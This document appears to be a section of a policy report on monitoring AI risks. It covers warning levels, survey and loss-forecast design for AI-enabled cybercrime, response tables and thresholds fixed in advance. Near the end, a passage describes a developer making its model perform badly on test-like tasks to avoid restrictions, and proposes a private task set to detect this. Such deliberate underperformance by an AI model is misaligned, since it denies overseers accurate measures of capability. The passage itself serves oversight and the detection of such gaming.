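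The warning levels also depend on the number of incidents, not the rate. As more people use AI, "multiple" incidents become almost certain even if each use becomes safer, so the level could rise and never come down. Measuring use and adding a rule for lowering the level would make the scheme more reliable. Analysts should also keep a file of worrying reports that match no indicator. The researchers warn that loss of control may come about in unforeseen ways, and a growing file would show that the list of indicators needs revising.

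### Monitoring AI-enabled cybercrime

For AI-enabled cybercrime, the core could be two repeated surveys. One would ask a panel of experts to forecast the losses the FBI will report for named years, using LEAP's existing wording. The other would ask the public whether anyone had tricked them into sending money or revealing a password in the past 12 months. It would mention AI only in later questions, because many victims don't know whether AI played a part. If 3% of people lose money to fraud each year, reliably detecting a rise to 4% would take about 5,300 respondents per round, which makes the public survey the most expensive part of the programme.

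The test suite should track both the best model available and the best open model that criminals could run cheaply, because Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen attackers use such models. It could measure the average cost of breaking into a practice network. Unlike a percentage score, cost has no ceiling, and it reflects the changes in speed and scale that the NCSC described. The practice networks should be private, and some should stay the same from year to year.

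The FBI's annual total is the natural statistic to use for losses. LEAP's experts forecast it for the panel's rapid-progress scenario and for a slow one, in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. Losses grew about 27% a year, from $10.3 billion in 2022 to $20.9 billion in 2025, and the last row of the table extends that growth.

| Losses reported to the FBI, $ billion | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
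|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP median, slow AI progress | 25 | 35 | 46 |
| LEAP median, rapid AI progress | 31 | 50 | 70 |
| Growth of 2022–25 continues | 26 | 42 | 86 |

If losses kept growing at their recent rate, they would exceed even the rapid-progress forecast by 2031. The median expert expects growth to slow in both scenarios, though the Forecasting Research Institute reports a one-in-four chance of losses of $93 billion or more in the rapid one. A high total would therefore be weak evidence that AI was responsible.

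Total losses can also change when the number of victims does not. SecurityWeek reports that losses rose 33% in 2024 while the number of complaints fell slightly. About 256,000 of that year's complaints involved a reported loss, averaging about $65,000, so some victims must have lost very large sums. A monitor should track the number of people who lost money and the typical loss as well as the total.

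To estimate the share of cases that involve AI, the monitor could pay the same security firms every quarter to check 200 randomly chosen past cases against a fixed list of signs of AI use. Publicity would affect this sample much less than it affects voluntary reports. Many uses of AI leave no trace, so the estimate would be too low, and it could fall if attackers became better at hiding their methods.

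The news triggers should be specific. An extra round would run if a national cyber agency reported a rise in its own cases, an AI company disclosed a large criminal operation, or someone documented an attack of a type missing from the test suite. Another story about a cloned voice would go into the incident file but wouldn't trigger a round.

The response would depend on the pattern across the sources.

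| Capability tests | Agency reports | Losses and sampled cases | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks get cheaper | No change | No change | Warn defenders and test more models |
| No change | Rise | No change | Check whether publicity explains the reports |
| Attacks get cheaper | Rise | Not yet available | Take temporary measures, such as shorter deadlines for security fixes |
| Any result | Any result | Losses and AI's share both rise | Consider lasting controls on access to AI models |
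| Any result | Any result | Losses rise but AI's share doesn't | Spend more on preventing fraud of every kind |

In autumn 2026, test results were strong and the NCSC was reporting more attacks, which came closest to the third row. The FBI published its 2025 figures on 6 April 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*, so the total for 2026 will probably not appear before April 2027. Waiting for it would have meant doing nothing for months. But because the NCSC gave no rate, the evidence justified only temporary measures.

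### Thresholds fixed in advance

Phrases such as "attacks get cheaper" need numerical thresholds, and it is best to choose them before the results arrive. Otherwise people who dislike a result can always argue that it falls just short of the threshold. Choosing thresholds early also lets the monitoring team estimate how often it will raise a false alarm.

Suppose each of three sources gives a false alarm in 10% of quarters and detects a real rise 60% of the time. If the programme acts on any one source, it will act wrongly in 27% of quarters, about once a year, and will detect 94% of real rises. If it requires two of the three, it will act wrongly in 2.8% of quarters, about once in nine years, but will detect only 65% of real rises. The looser rule suits cheap, reversible measures, and the stricter one suits expensive ones. These figures assume the sources' errors are independent, so sources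 that all respond to the same news would produce more false alarms under the stricter rule.

A published threshold invites gaming. If a developer knows its model will face restrictions once break-ins cost less than $100 each, it has a reason to make the model do badly on anything that resembles the test. NAEP faced a similar concern in the 1990s, when politicians were discussing a voluntary national test. Haertel recounts that Kolen, another researcher, proposed keeping the long-term series separate, partly in case high stakes distorted the main one. An AI monitor could likewise attach consequences to one set of tasks and keep a second, private set without any. If a model did much worse on the first set than on the second, the monitor would have reason to suspect gaming.

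Thresholds also become obsolete. A loss total of $31 billion would match LEAP's rapid-progress forecast for 2026 but fall below even its slow-progress forecast for 2028. A threshold can also lose the whole category it depends on, as when OpenAI removed persuasion from its risk framework in 2025. Each threshold should have an expiry date, after which the monitor has to renew or replace it.

The thresholds will probably not cover every danger, so the people in charge need the power to act early, or to hold back when an alarm seems mistaken. They should have to publish their reasons on the day they use this power and record the decision in the alarm log, so that the thresholds don't become meaningless.
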